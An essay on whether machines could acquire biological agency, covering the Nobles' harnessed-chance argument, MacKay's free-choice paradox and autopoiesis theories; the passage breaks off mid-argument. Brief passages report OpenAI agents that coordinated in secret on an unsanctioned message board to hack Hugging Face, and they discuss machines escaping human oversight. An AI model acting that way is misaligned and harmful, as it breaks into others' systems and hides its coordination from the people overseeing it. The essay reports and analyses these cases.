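# Could machines acquire biological agency, and is agency rather than intelligence the real danger from AI?

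## What intelligence, agency and responsibility mean here

The debate over machine agency is about whether an artificial system could act independently for its own purposes, or whether every machine only carries out purposes that people have given it. Several biologists have proposed that a machine's intelligence poses no threat to humanity but that its agency would. In their view, an agent is causally independent, has its own purposes and uses chance creatively, and only living things have been agents so far. The rival view is that a capable machine pursuing a goal can do enormous harm whether or not it has anything in common with a living thing.

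Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. People who talk about AI risk tend to conflate intelligence, agency, consciousness and responsibility, probably because a healthy adult human has all four, though many other things have only one or two.

### Four things that come apart

Intelligence is the capacity to solve many kinds of problem flexibly, in many surroundings. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, both at the University of Michigan, use the word in roughly this way in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). A chess program has a great deal of intelligence of a narrow kind, and the best ones beat every human player. Yet it never starts a game unprompted, losing does it no harm, and it can sit unopened on a disk for ten years without deteriorating. Ali Hossaini, of the engineering department at King's College London, makes the general point in *Modelling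 the Threat from AI* (2025) that intelligence does not in itself motivate behaviour.

Agency is the capacity to act. Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, contrast it with the movement of a billiard ball hit by another ball. A bacterium has agency but almost no intelligence. It has no brain or nerves, but it takes in energy, rebuilds its own parts and changes its surroundings in ways that keep it going. Hossaini compares it with a virus, which also carries genetic material and infects people but does nothing outside a host cell. The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, hold that only cells have even the minimal form of agency, which includes bacteria but excludes viruses.

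The history of computing fits the idea that a machine can have intelligence without agency. Almost forty years ago, the computer scientist Hans Moravec remarked that it is far easier to make computers play checkers as well as an adult than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* extends his remark to agency, using the example of a mouse that raids a pantry day after day and looks after itself better than the most sophisticated robots can. Robots have improved, but Chai and Railton, in a paper updated in July 2026, still describe them as largely in research and early deployment.

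Whether a chess program counts as an agent depends on what we mean by agency. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton count it as a specialised kind of agent because it has a goal, forms expectations about where a move will lead, chooses, and learns from the result. They mean *functional agency*, which is goal-directed behaviour that people can best explain by treating the system as having aims and beliefs, whatever it is made of. *Biological agency* is the capacity of a living thing to act from within itself, for its own ends, in ways that help keep it in existence. AlphaZero plausibly has some functional agency, but it has no biological agency.

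Consciousness is a separate matter. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences such as pains and colours, from access consciousness, which is the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide thought and action. Chai and Railton see little reason to credit today's AI agents with phenomenal consciousness, but they see a possible beginning of access consciousness in systems that build models of themselves. It isn't obvious that agency needs either kind. Soto and Sonnenschein list sentience among the marks of organisms but don't include it in their minimal definition of an agent, and one can accept that a bacterium acts for itself without supposing that it feels anything.

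A *responsible agent* is one that people can properly hold to account for what it does. Causing harm is not enough, since a falling roof tile can injure a passer-by and nobody blames the tile. The Nobles tie responsibility closely to agency. They write that when a book or a database is wrong, the blame belongs to the humans who made it, because those humans are agents. On their account, then, only agents can be responsible. Agency is not sufficient, though, since a bacterium that kills a patient is a biological agent and people can't properly hold it to account. Going by the Nobles' discussion, humans also have a social life in which shared ideas of right and wrong can influence their choices.

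It is less clear whether a responsible agent must also be alive. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with corporations, which pursue goals and are legally accountable for what they do, though they are not organisms. He asks whether humans are always responsible for what such entities do, or whether the entities could bear responsibility themselves.

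### The textbook's agent and the biologist's

Computer scientists define agents much more broadly than biologists do. Hossaini quotes the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as something that perceives and acts in an environment, and a rational agent as one that acts to get the best outcome it can expect. A motion-sensitive light switch is arguably an agent by this definition.

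Chai and Railton deal with the light switch by treating agency as a matter of degree. They ask how far a system can represent its surroundings, hold goals, form expectations about what its actions will achieve, choose between actions, plan, learn from surprises, and do all of this without outside control. The light switch can do almost none of it. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up can do a little more. They put the vacuum in the same low range as a sponge larva, which swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They see little reason to deny either some claim to being an agent.

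In industry, *AI agent* now usually means software that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Companies usually build these agents on a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. This use of the word leaves open whether the software is an agent in any deeper sense.

Biologists start from the cell. Hossaini merges two definitions by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman: an autonomous agent is a system that makes the compounds its own chemistry needs, can reproduce, and captures energy to drive repeated cycles of physical work. Soto and Sonnenschein ask for something similar in less chemical terms. Their agent maintains itself, changes its surroundings to its own benefit, anticipates outcomes when it chooses, and can fail. (Two technical terms go with the self-maintenance: *autopoiesis*, for a system that continually makes its own components and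 boundary, and *organisational closure*, for parts that produce and maintain one another.)

A bacterium that swims towards sugar and a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charging dock both perceive, act and end up with more energy, so the textbook definition covers them equally. But the bacterium uses the sugar to rebuild the body that did the swimming, and it will soon cease to exist if it keeps missing the sugar. A vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stays intact and can be recharged a year later. Hossaini describes the engineers' approach as working from the outside in. They begin with the behaviour they want, design algorithms that mimic motivation, and grade the results much as an employer grades a worker. The bacterium does well or badly depending on whether it survives, rather than on whether it meets someone else's standard.

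Both definitions are acceptable, but they cover different classes of thing, so an argument that switches from one to the other proves nothing. This mistake is easy to make in either direction. One person might see software book flights unaided and conclude that machines have acquired wills of their own, while another might note that no computer metabolises and conclude that none can persistently pursue a goal.

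### Where the argument came from

The biologists were arguing against an older idea about intelligence. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, gave that idea its classic form in talks in the early 1960s, published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

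Hossaini's complaint is about that proviso. He argues that writers who took up Good's idea assume a machine will escape human oversight once it is intelligent enough, although nobody has ever observed a tool becoming a free agent. This is a fair challenge to those writers, but Good himself did not quite make the assumption. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He was therefore worried about the machines' aims as well as their intelligence.

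Hossaini also calls the explosion "logically possible but biologically implausible". That claim looks weaker now than when he wrote it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the company's own research. Both estimates are rough. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. The company's researchers also still use the models mainly as assistants, so people remain part of Good's loop. Even so, AI has begun to help improve AI, without any machine having to feed itself or reproduce.

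The argument about agency began in 2016, when Randolph Kent, then a fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, asked Hossaini to consider whether AI might become hostile. Hossaini answered with an essay that shifted the question from intelligence to agency. *RUSI Journal* published it on 29 November 2019 in a forum, *Future Threats* (2019), by De Angelis, Hossaini and colleagues, with replies from the Nobles and from Soto and Sonnenschein. The forum was part of a special issue on AI, which its guest editors, Dear and Hossaini (2019), introduced in *The AI Special Issue*. In 2025 *Organisms*, a biology journal hosted by Sapienza University of Rome, republished the essay and the biologists' replies in a special issue with Hossaini as guest editor. Soto and Sonnenschein are associate editors of that journal.

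So this was largely a conversation among colleagues. Hossaini himself credits the four biologists with informing his position, which means that their agreement with him on the main point should not count as independent confirmation of it. (They disagree with him on other points, including how likely machine agency is.)

### What AI agents do now

Although these texts were published in 2025, they largely predate today's AI agents. The newest research in Hossaini's essay is from 2019, and the newest work the Nobles cite is from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Soto and Sonnenschein revised theirs to cite papers from 2023, but none of the three texts discusses language models. This hardly matters for the claims about what living things are, but it matters more for the Nobles' comparison of AI with books and databases, which suited the software of 2018 better than it suits software that can work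 by itself for hours.

By late 2026 AI agents do this. METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures a task by how long a skilled human needs for it. In METR's original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. The new survey adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the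 code that serves models to users. Agents do even worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Humans still supply most of the end goals, as Chai and Railton note, and the agents work out the sub-goals and plans. These can be very different from anything a human intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

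None of these agents grows, feeds itself or dies, so none is an agent in Soto and Sonnenschein's sense, but several of them broke into another company's computers. The biologists' argument tends to merge the question of whether a machine could have biological agency with the question of whether the danger from AI depends on it. A proof that no machine can have biological agency would be very good news only if the danger does depend on it.

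## The Nobles' argument that agency, not intelligence, is the threat

Denis Noble is an emeritus professor of physiology at Oxford, and his brother Raymond is an honorary senior lecturer at University College London's Institute for Women's Health. Their paper on artificial agency is five pages long and moves quickly between immunology, philosophy and nursery rhymes, so it helps to lay the argument out as a list. Noble and Noble argue roughly as follows:

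1. Stored intelligence has never threatened humanity. People have kept facts in books for thousands of years, and more recently in databases, and have benefited enormously.
2. Only agents bear responsibility, and books and databases are not agents.
3. An agent needs causal independence, intentionality and creativity.
4. Organisms get these by harnessing stochasticity, which means putting chance to use.
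5. Adding randomness to an algorithm does not amount to harnessing it, because humans put the randomness there.

They conclude that today's AI is a tool, and that the threat would come from an artificial agent if anyone managed to build one.

The first two premises give the argument little support. The first relies on the good record of books and databases, which is weak evidence about software that acts by itself, and the second is about blame rather than danger. The other three are more interesting because together they imply that present-day AI is not an agent.

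The Nobles take two of the conditions in the third premise from other researchers. Causal independence comes from the biologist Keith Farnsworth and means roughly that what a system does next depends partly on its own organisation. Intentionality comes from Hans Liljenström and here means a sense of purpose that drives behaviour, although philosophers also use the word for the "aboutness" of thoughts. The Nobles hold that an agent is creative in that it chooses what to do, and anticipates what other agents will choose, without simply following a predetermined algorithm. They extend agency even to bacterial films and slime moulds in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (Noble and Noble, 2017), and allow that networks of molecules inside a cell might qualify in principle.

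The Nobles argue that organisms harness stochasticity, or chance variation, by generating variation where it is useful and keeping the variants that fit the problem. They contrast this with throwing two fair dice, where every combination is equally likely and nothing favours a useful result. Organisms also rely on chance, but they make useful outcomes much more common by limiting where chance operates and what happens to the results.

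### How the immune system uses chance

Their main example is how the body makes antibodies, the proteins that bind to viruses, bacteria and other invaders. Each antibody binds to one kind of molecular shape, but the shapes on the next invader are unpredictable. The Nobles call this problem a template puzzle and compare it to finding a key for an unfamiliar lock.

The antibodies come from B cells, a type of white blood cell. When an invader arrives, a few B cells usually happen to carry an antibody that grips it, though not very well. These cells gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes, and start to divide. There, an enzyme called AID damages the DNA that encodes the gripping part of the antibody by converting cytosine, one of the four DNA letters, into uracil, which does not belong in DNA. According to *Aberrant Somatic Hypermutation at Super-enhancer Drives B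 Cell Lymphoma Transformation*, the cell then repairs the damage with the help of an error-prone enzyme, and the errors become mutations. Immunologists call this somatic hypermutation.

Noble and Noble quote a rate of about one mutation per 1,000 bases (DNA letters) each time a B cell divides, a million times the normal rate in the body's cells. Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, give the same rate per base. The relevant stretches of DNA total about 700 of the genome's roughly three billion bases, so a new B cell gains about 0.7 mutations there on average. At the normal rate, a mutation would occur there about once in 1.4 million divisions.

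Most mutations that affect the antibody make it worse, so the process needs a way to select the better ones. The B cells move to another part of the germinal centre, where those that bind the invader best receive signals to divide again. Cells whose antibodies don't fit die, and the survivors go back to mutate again. By the end, according to *Aberrant Somatic Hypermutation at Super-enhancer Drives B Cell Lymphoma Transformation*, each antibody gene has about nine mutations in its variable region, and the antibody binds nearly 100 times more strongly.

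B cells limit when they mutate as well as where. A B cell that gets an especially strong signal can fill a germinal centre of 2,000 cells with its descendants in a few days, and these divide several times with no test in between. Pae and colleagues calculated that if the cells mutated at a constant rate, ten divisions would leave only about 18 of 1,024 cells with the original version of one of the two antibody genes. But when they sequenced cells from 12 such bursts in mice, they estimated that several hundred cells in each had identical copies of that gene. When they forced B cells to divide rapidly, mutation stopped for about two days, then resumed at a nearly normal rate. This is probably because B cells mutate during a pause between divisions, which rapidly dividing cells skip until their last division. The Nobles don't cite this work, but it supports their claim that the body constrains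 chance.

The Nobles call the process "pin-point targeting", which slightly overstates its precision. How B cells confine the mutations to the right stretch of DNA is still poorly understood, according to *The Role of DNA Repair in Immunological Diversity*, and hypermutation sometimes mutates other DNA and helps to turn B cells into a lymphoma, a type of cancer. The search also misses some improvements. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* documents that germinal centres in mice strictly weed out mutations that weaken an antibody's grip, but largely miss mutations that would strengthen it if those mutations rarely arise. This fits the Nobles' view that an antibody only has to be good enough, just as a key can open a lock without being a perfect fit.

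Some bacteria do something comparable with stretches of repeated DNA that mutate especially often and work as switches. Seven two-way switches can produce up to 128 variants, so a population of bacteria can try out many forms without changing the rest of the genome. Noble and Noble use this example to argue that harnessed chance is common in living things, not peculiar to the immune system.

Most immunologists would accept the outline of this biology, but they might dispute the Nobles' description of it as purposive. Pae and colleagues describe the same process as Darwinian selection among cells. The Nobles accept that natural selection operates among the cells, that hypermutation evolved by ordinary mutation and selection, and that the process looks blind if one considers only the DNA. But they find purpose in the whole loop, in which the body detects an invader, raises the mutation rate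 in one place, tests the results and keeps the successes. They write that this is what people mean by a goal-oriented system.

The Nobles explain how the loop works using the Weasel program, which the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote for his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program starts with 28 random characters and has to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Producing it by pure chance would take far longer than the age of the universe. If the program keeps the correct characters and varies the others, it needs only 43 rounds. The Nobles compare this to a gambler at a fruit machine who holds two lemons and spins the remaining wheel.

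So their model of harnessed chance is an algorithm. They point out that a programmer chose Weasel's target, whereas the immune system's goal of protecting the body arose within the organism. If that is the important difference, the fifth premise is about where a system's purposes come from, and randomness matters less than the Nobles suggest.

### From antibodies to choices

Noble and Noble think that organisms make choices in much the same way. A reflex can deal with routine problems. When no reflex will do, the problem serves as the template, chance processes in the organism generate possible answers, and a comparator (a process that checks them against the problem) picks one that fits.

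On the Nobles' account, a free choice can be unpredictable beforehand and reasonable afterwards because chance supplies the options, and the reason lies in the fit between the option and the problem. For example, a woman who gets home at night and finds that she has lost her key might think of the neighbour who keeps a spare, the back window, or a locksmith. If chance events in her brain affect which comes to mind first, nobody could have predicted with certainty that she would ring the neighbour's bell, but anyone can see why she did once she has rung it. If the evening could start again, she might climb through the window instead, and that would be reasonable too.

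The Nobles acknowledge that two steps in this account are speculative. The first is that organisms harness chance throughout the search for an answer. The second, which they call "a further speculation", is that the organism then controls the comparison between the options and the problem. They also describe the whole theory as idealised and say that they use "template" and "fit" as metaphors. Their 2017 paper likewise put the extension from genes to behaviour under the heading "Speculation 2".

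That leaves the immunology and the fact that nervous systems are noisy. The channels that let ions through the membrane of a nerve cell open and close partly at random, and the Nobles cite evidence of randomness at every level from there up to decision-making. But this doesn't show that the brain uses noise to generate options. In the immune system, researchers know what triggers the extra mutations, which stretch of DNA they mostly affect, and how the body tests the results. The Nobles identify no equivalent trigger or test in the brain. They present the theory as empirically testable, but their paper doesn't propose an experiment.

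The nearest thing to a mechanism is Gerald Edelman's theory that the brain works by selection among groups of nerve cells. In *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder*, Denis Noble suggests that conscious, intentional behaviour may well depend on this kind of selection. Francis Crick had objected that Edelman's theory isn't really a theory of evolution, because it contains nothing that copies itself as genes do. Noble replies that it doesn't need to be one, because an organism only needs a repertoire of possible actions from which it can choose one that makes sense. This seems to answer Crick, but it doesn't explain how the brain produces the repertoire or chooses from it.

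The two-stage idea is not new either. Nautilus' *The Noise None of Us Can Live Without* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version from 1978, in which a partly undetermined "consideration-generator" supplies a person with things to think about and the person rejects the irrelevant ones. The Nobles add to it by tying it to a known biological process and claiming that something similar happens in every organism.

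The Nobles' use of the word "rational" is also a problem. They mean that a decision was rational to the agent, who owns it, even if it wasn't the most logical or intelligent response. They suggest that the endowment effect, people's tendency to favour what they already have, may explain why people feel that their imperfect choices are their own. But people are good at finding reasons for things they have already done. If a choice counts as rational because the chooser stands by it afterwards, the fact that it looks reasonable in retrospect is poor evidence that a comparator picked it because it was reasonable.

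### Poker, porridge and prunes

Noble and Noble argue that life is more like poker than chess. A chess piece can move only in a few known ways, but living things must deal with others who try to anticipate them, under rules that may be unclear or broken. A buffalo tries to guess which way a lion will turn while the lion tries to guess what the buffalo expects. Jack goes up the hill partly to fetch water and partly because he loves Jill, and nobody can measure how strongly that love will affect him on a given day. The Nobles think an algorithm can take us only as far as the instruction to spin a wheel of chance.

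Poker is an awkward example for the Nobles. Its rules are as fixed as those of chess, and the main difference is that players can hide their cards and bluff. Computer programs have beaten leading professionals at poker since 2017, partly by varying their bets at random so that opponents could not infer their cards. The Nobles would probably answer that programmers supplied the randomness. But programmers also supplied everything in a chess program, so on this view it makes no difference whether life resembles poker or chess.

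The Nobles then turn to Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory, AI and the brain. In a 1960 paper, MacKay argued that a free choice is "logically indeterminate" for the person making it, even if the brain is a deterministic machine. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, traces the idea to a paradox MacKay presented in about 1952 to the Ratio Club, a small group of scientists in London that included Alan Turing. MacKay had imagined people inspecting their own brains, and realised that looking would change some of what they were looking at.

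MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, explains the argument with a choice between porridge and prunes. Suppose your brain is deterministic, and an observer who knows everything about it has worked out that you will choose porridge. If the observer keeps quiet, you will. But if the observer tells you, the news changes your brain, so it is no longer in the state on which the prediction was based. The observer can try to allow for the effect of telling you, but must then allow for the effect of the revised prediction, and so on without end. You remain free to go along with the prediction or defy it. A sneeze is different because, at a late enough stage, you will sneeze even if someone tells you that you are about to. For MacKay, this difference separates voluntary actions from involuntary ones.

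Coghill finds that MacKay's original version commits a modal fallacy, which roughly means confusing the claim that one thing must follow from another with the claim that the thing that follows must be true. He thinks restating the argument in terms of possible worlds can repair it.

The Nobles mostly agree with MacKay but complain that he left out the harnessing of chance. MacKay had written that people could watch a film of their own past brain processes and accept, as any onlooker would, that their physical past was determined. The Nobles answer that if the same events could start over, chance might lead to a different choice, so the person watching the film could still say the action had not been predetermined.

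Calling this an "important omission" is unfair to MacKay, who had considered chance and decided that free choice didn't need it. In the porridge article he calls physical indeterminacy "both unnecessary and undesirable" in the brain process that makes a valid choice. He argued that a choice unconnected to the prior state of the brain would also be unconnected to what the person had been thinking, which would make them less responsible for it. He accepted that chance might affect which ideas and facts come to mind, which is very close to the first stage of the Nobles' theory. The two accounts are therefore more compatible than the Nobles suggest, although MacKay thought people would be just as free without chance.

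MacKay was also writing about a different puzzle. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he warned against confusing his point with the distinction between what people can predict and what they can explain in retrospect, which is the distinction the Nobles rely on. In their theory, nobody can predict a choice because chance has not yet produced the options. MacKay held that a silent onlooker might predict the choice perfectly, and that only the chooser lacks a prediction they would be bound to accept.

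MacKay's argument therefore does little to distinguish organisms from machines. A very simple program can defeat every prediction it is given by printing 0 when told it will print 1, and 1 when told it will print 0, yet nobody would call it free. If anything, MacKay's work counts against the fourth premise, because he describes a kind of responsible choice that a fully deterministic brain could make. Denis Noble takes the opposite view in *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream*, where he writes that without the functional use of chance there could be no choice, and organisms would be automata. The immune system shows that using chance is one good way to find new solutions, but it doesn't show that chance is necessary.

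### Impossible, or only difficult?

The Nobles are inconsistent about whether anyone could build an artificial agent. They say AI researchers would need to reproduce the way organisms harness chance at many levels at once, from their molecules up to their social lives. In their abstract, they write that algorithmic systems "cannot replicate this multi-level process", even with randomness included. In the body, they write that building AI systems that replicate it is "not impossible", though it may be difficult. In the paper's last sentence, they wonder whether non-human agency is possible at all.

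By "algorithmic systems" the Nobles may mean conventional programs with a random number generator attached. If so, a different kind of machine might still acquire agency. The rest of the abstract fits this reading, since it describes what creating artificial agency would take.

Even so, their premises support the conclusion that machine agency would be difficult to achieve, not that it is impossible. The fifth premise, that randomness alone is insufficient, is easy to accept, since a chess program that sometimes moves at random just plays worse chess. But this doesn't rule out an algorithm that generates variations where they are useful, tests them and keeps the good ones. To show that machine agency is impossible, the Nobles would need to identify some part of that process that no machine could carry out, and they don't attempt this. The task is harder because their theory of choice is still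 speculative, and it is hard to prove that machines will never reproduce a mechanism that nobody has yet found in the brain.

The Nobles are also inconsistent about the threat. They open their paper by saying that humanity faces no real threat from artificial intelligence. They end by warning that artificial agency is a real threat and should be carefully regulated before anyone succeeds in creating it. They add that we already know the harm caused by failing to regulate the exploitation of AI. This is odd after such an opening, because it implies that AI has already done harm without being an agent.

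The abstract contains a more careful claim, that AI as currently conceived poses no threat "of responsible agency". This follows if agency requires harnessed chance and current AI doesn't harness it. But it doesn't rule out any other danger from AI. To support their opening claim, the Nobles would also need the premise that only agents can seriously threaten humanity.

The Nobles also say little about why an artificial agent would be dangerous. The closest they come to a reason is that it would be unpredictable. They regard an AI that merely obeys people, or whose behaviour is entirely predictable, as a tool, whereas people would have to live with the uncertainty of an artificial agent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers don't fit either category well, because they had no biological agency but were neither obedient nor predictable. The Nobles give no reason to think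 that such software is safe.

The Nobles' call for regulation is just as brief and doesn't specify what the rules should forbid. If their premises are right, regulators who want to prevent artificial agency should worry about attempts to copy the way organisms use chance, and would learn very little from a model's scores on intelligence tests. Creating such agents would also raise ethical problems about how people ought to treat them. The Nobles leave open whether a machine that harnessed chance as organisms do would be alive, but remark that if it were, the distinction between artificial and natural would disappear.

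## Why some biologists hold that only living things are agents

The Nobles' premises do not rule out a machine that uses chance as organisms do. Other biologists and philosophers make a stricter case against machine agency. They argue that an agent has to make and maintain itself, as living things do, because otherwise it has nothing at stake in what it does.

### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s. They were arguing against the idea that one special molecule, such as DNA, explains life. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) place the theory in a tradition that explains life by the relations among the parts. The embryologist Paul Weiss, who belonged to that tradition, pointed out that a living cell and a bag of the same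 compounds differ only in their organisation.

A very simple cell is enough to show how this works. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran describes one in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025). It is a protocell, a simple precursor of living cells, and it contains three chemicals, A, B and C. It takes in food (F), gives off waste (W) and produces membrane molecules (M) through three reactions:

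- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

One round of these reactions uses up one A and one food molecule, and produces two As, one waste molecule and one membrane molecule. The cell therefore gains an A each time, which lets it run more reactions in the next round. The membrane molecules assemble themselves into a bag around the chemicals. The reactions would stop without this bag, because A, B and C would drift apart. The reactions also keep the bag from disintegrating by replacing its membrane molecules as they decay.

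The rates also have to be right. B must produce membrane molecules fast enough to replace the ones that decay. The membrane must let food in fast enough to keep the reactions going, but slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst. Barandiaran considers this the simplest case of a norm, since how the parts ought to behave depends on what the cell needs to continue existing, not on a designer's wishes.

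Circularity alone is not enough to make something alive. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, but nobody considers the water cycle an organism. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, argue that the theory of autopoiesis doesn't explain clearly enough how organisms differ from the many cycles in non-living nature. They try to fix this by distinguishing between processes and constraints. A process is a change, such as a chemical reaction. A constraint influences a process but stays the same while the process takes place. A slope, for example, is a constraint on a ball that rolls down it. Enzymes are constraints too, since they speed up reactions and come out of them intact.

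The ball does nothing to build or repair the slope, but in an organism the constraints wear out and depend on one another for their replacement. *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025) gives the example of an enzyme. When it eventually breaks down, the cell makes a new one with the help of ribosomes, which build proteins and are also constraints. A set of constraints has closure if each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. In a cell, for example, enzymes help make the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the machinery that makes new enzymes.

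Organisational closure means that the parts of a cell depend on one another in a closed circle. Food and waste still flow through the cell all the time, and it would die if they stopped. A computer has no such circle. Its processor constrains the flow of electric current, but the current does not build or repair the processor, and Montévil and Mossio point out that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart.

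Montévil and Mossio leave open whether everything with closure is alive and whether everything alive has closure. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think closure is highly unlikely to occur outside biology but allow that ecosystems might have it. If they do, that would suggest closure isn't sufficient for agency, since an ecosystem doesn't seem to do anything as a whole. Soto and Sonnenschein say that ecosystems contain agents but are not agents themselves.

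### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), try to say what else an agent needs. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, and doesn't rely on an observer to decide where it begins and ends.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, at least some of the time.
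- **Normativity:** the system acts according to goals or norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A clock fails the individuality condition. It counts as one thing because people use it to tell the time, whereas a cell creates its own boundary by continually rebuilding its membrane.

Asymmetry is harder to define. Barandiaran and colleagues express it as Δp = H(S), which means that for a limited time the agent's own state, S, changes some of the conditions, p, that govern how it and its environment affect each other. A person who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as a person who slips, but by jumping, the diver changed the conditions under which gravity and the air would act on her. Asymmetry therefore can't depend on who dominates the motion. It also can't depend simply on which side supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the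 wind carries it. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the formula is incomplete, since the person building the model often decides what to treat as a condition.

The normativity condition excludes the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which come from a person's own body but don't serve any goal of hers. A system can also have its norms satisfied without acting, as when a cat gives her kittens the warmth they need.

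A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane. It uses energy from its own metabolism to drive its flagella, the whip-like tails that propel it. And it adjusts their rotation as the sugar concentration changes, which helps keep its metabolism going.

Barandiaran and colleagues set conditions for agency that seem to rule out flames and viruses, although they don't discuss either. A candle flame has a rudimentary individuality, because its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it can't protect itself when its circumstances change. Barandiaran makes the same point about tornadoes, which can't prevent themselves from disappearing when the weather changes. He adds that the simplest systems of this kind, unlike cells, don't have different parts with different jobs.

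A virus has specialised parts, and evolution has made it very good at getting copied, so it looks more like an agent. But it does not meet the criteria of individuality and asymmetry, because the host cell does the copying and a virus does nothing on its own. Soto and Sonnenschein accept that viruses seem to have a goal of self-preservation, but argue that they lack the organisation to pursue it by themselves.

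Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same conditions to large language models. They conclude that a model fails on individuality because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. They also conclude that it fails on normativity because it doesn't generate its own goals, and partly fails on asymmetry because it isn't the sustained source of its interactions. Their conclusion about asymmetry looks weaker now that AI agents can work for hours after a single instruction. But they still seem right about individuality, because the programming an AI agent does in a day does nothing to keep its hardware running.

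Barandiaran and Almendros still take language models seriously. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and warn that people who see such models as mere statistics tend to overlook both their risks and their benefits.

The three conditions also don't require an agent to be alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues write that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. On their view, the processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or even social habits. A robot whose habits depended on one another, and which acted to preserve them, might qualify without having a metabolism. So their definition excludes ordinary robots, but it gives engineers criteria they could try to meet. Soto and Sonnenschein quote the definition in their own argument and remark that it "easily suggests" living things, which ties agency more closely to life than Barandiaran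 and colleagues do.

### Soto and Sonnenschein's four grounds

Soto and Sonnenschein think machines are unlikely to develop even the minimal agency that a bacterium has. They base this view on four features of organisms: self-maintenance, historicity, dependence on particular materials, and norms.

The concept of closure makes the point about self-maintenance precise. Soto and Sonnenschein argue that an AI system could not maintain or reproduce itself, or generate its own hardware, which people design.

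They use "historicity" to mean that every organism comes from an earlier organism and carries the results of a long evolutionary history. A flame, by contrast, can start wherever there is fuel, air and enough heat, and a chemist can study it without knowing about any previous flame. Soto and Sonnenschein add that evolution creates possibilities that didn't exist before. When fish evolved swim bladders, for instance, bacteria gained a new place to live. In classical physics, a scientist can specify all of a system's possible states (its phase space) in advance, but Soto and Sonnenschein think biologists can't.

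Historicity is a good way to distinguish organisms from flames, but it is a strange requirement for agency. If life began with non-living chemicals, the first organism had no parent. Either that organism wasn't an agent, even though its nearly identical offspring were, or a thing can be an agent without coming from an organism. Similarly, if chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, it could swim, feed and divide exactly like other bacteria, and it would be odd to deny that it was an agent because of where it came from.

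Soto and Sonnenschein say that what DNA, proteins and membranes do is inseparable from what they are made of, so there is no biological "software" that could run on something else. A hammer, by contrast, can be made from many different materials as long as it still drives in nails. They suggest that agency, like life, must be inseparable from its natural materials.

I don't think this follows, and other critics of machine agency don't accept it either.

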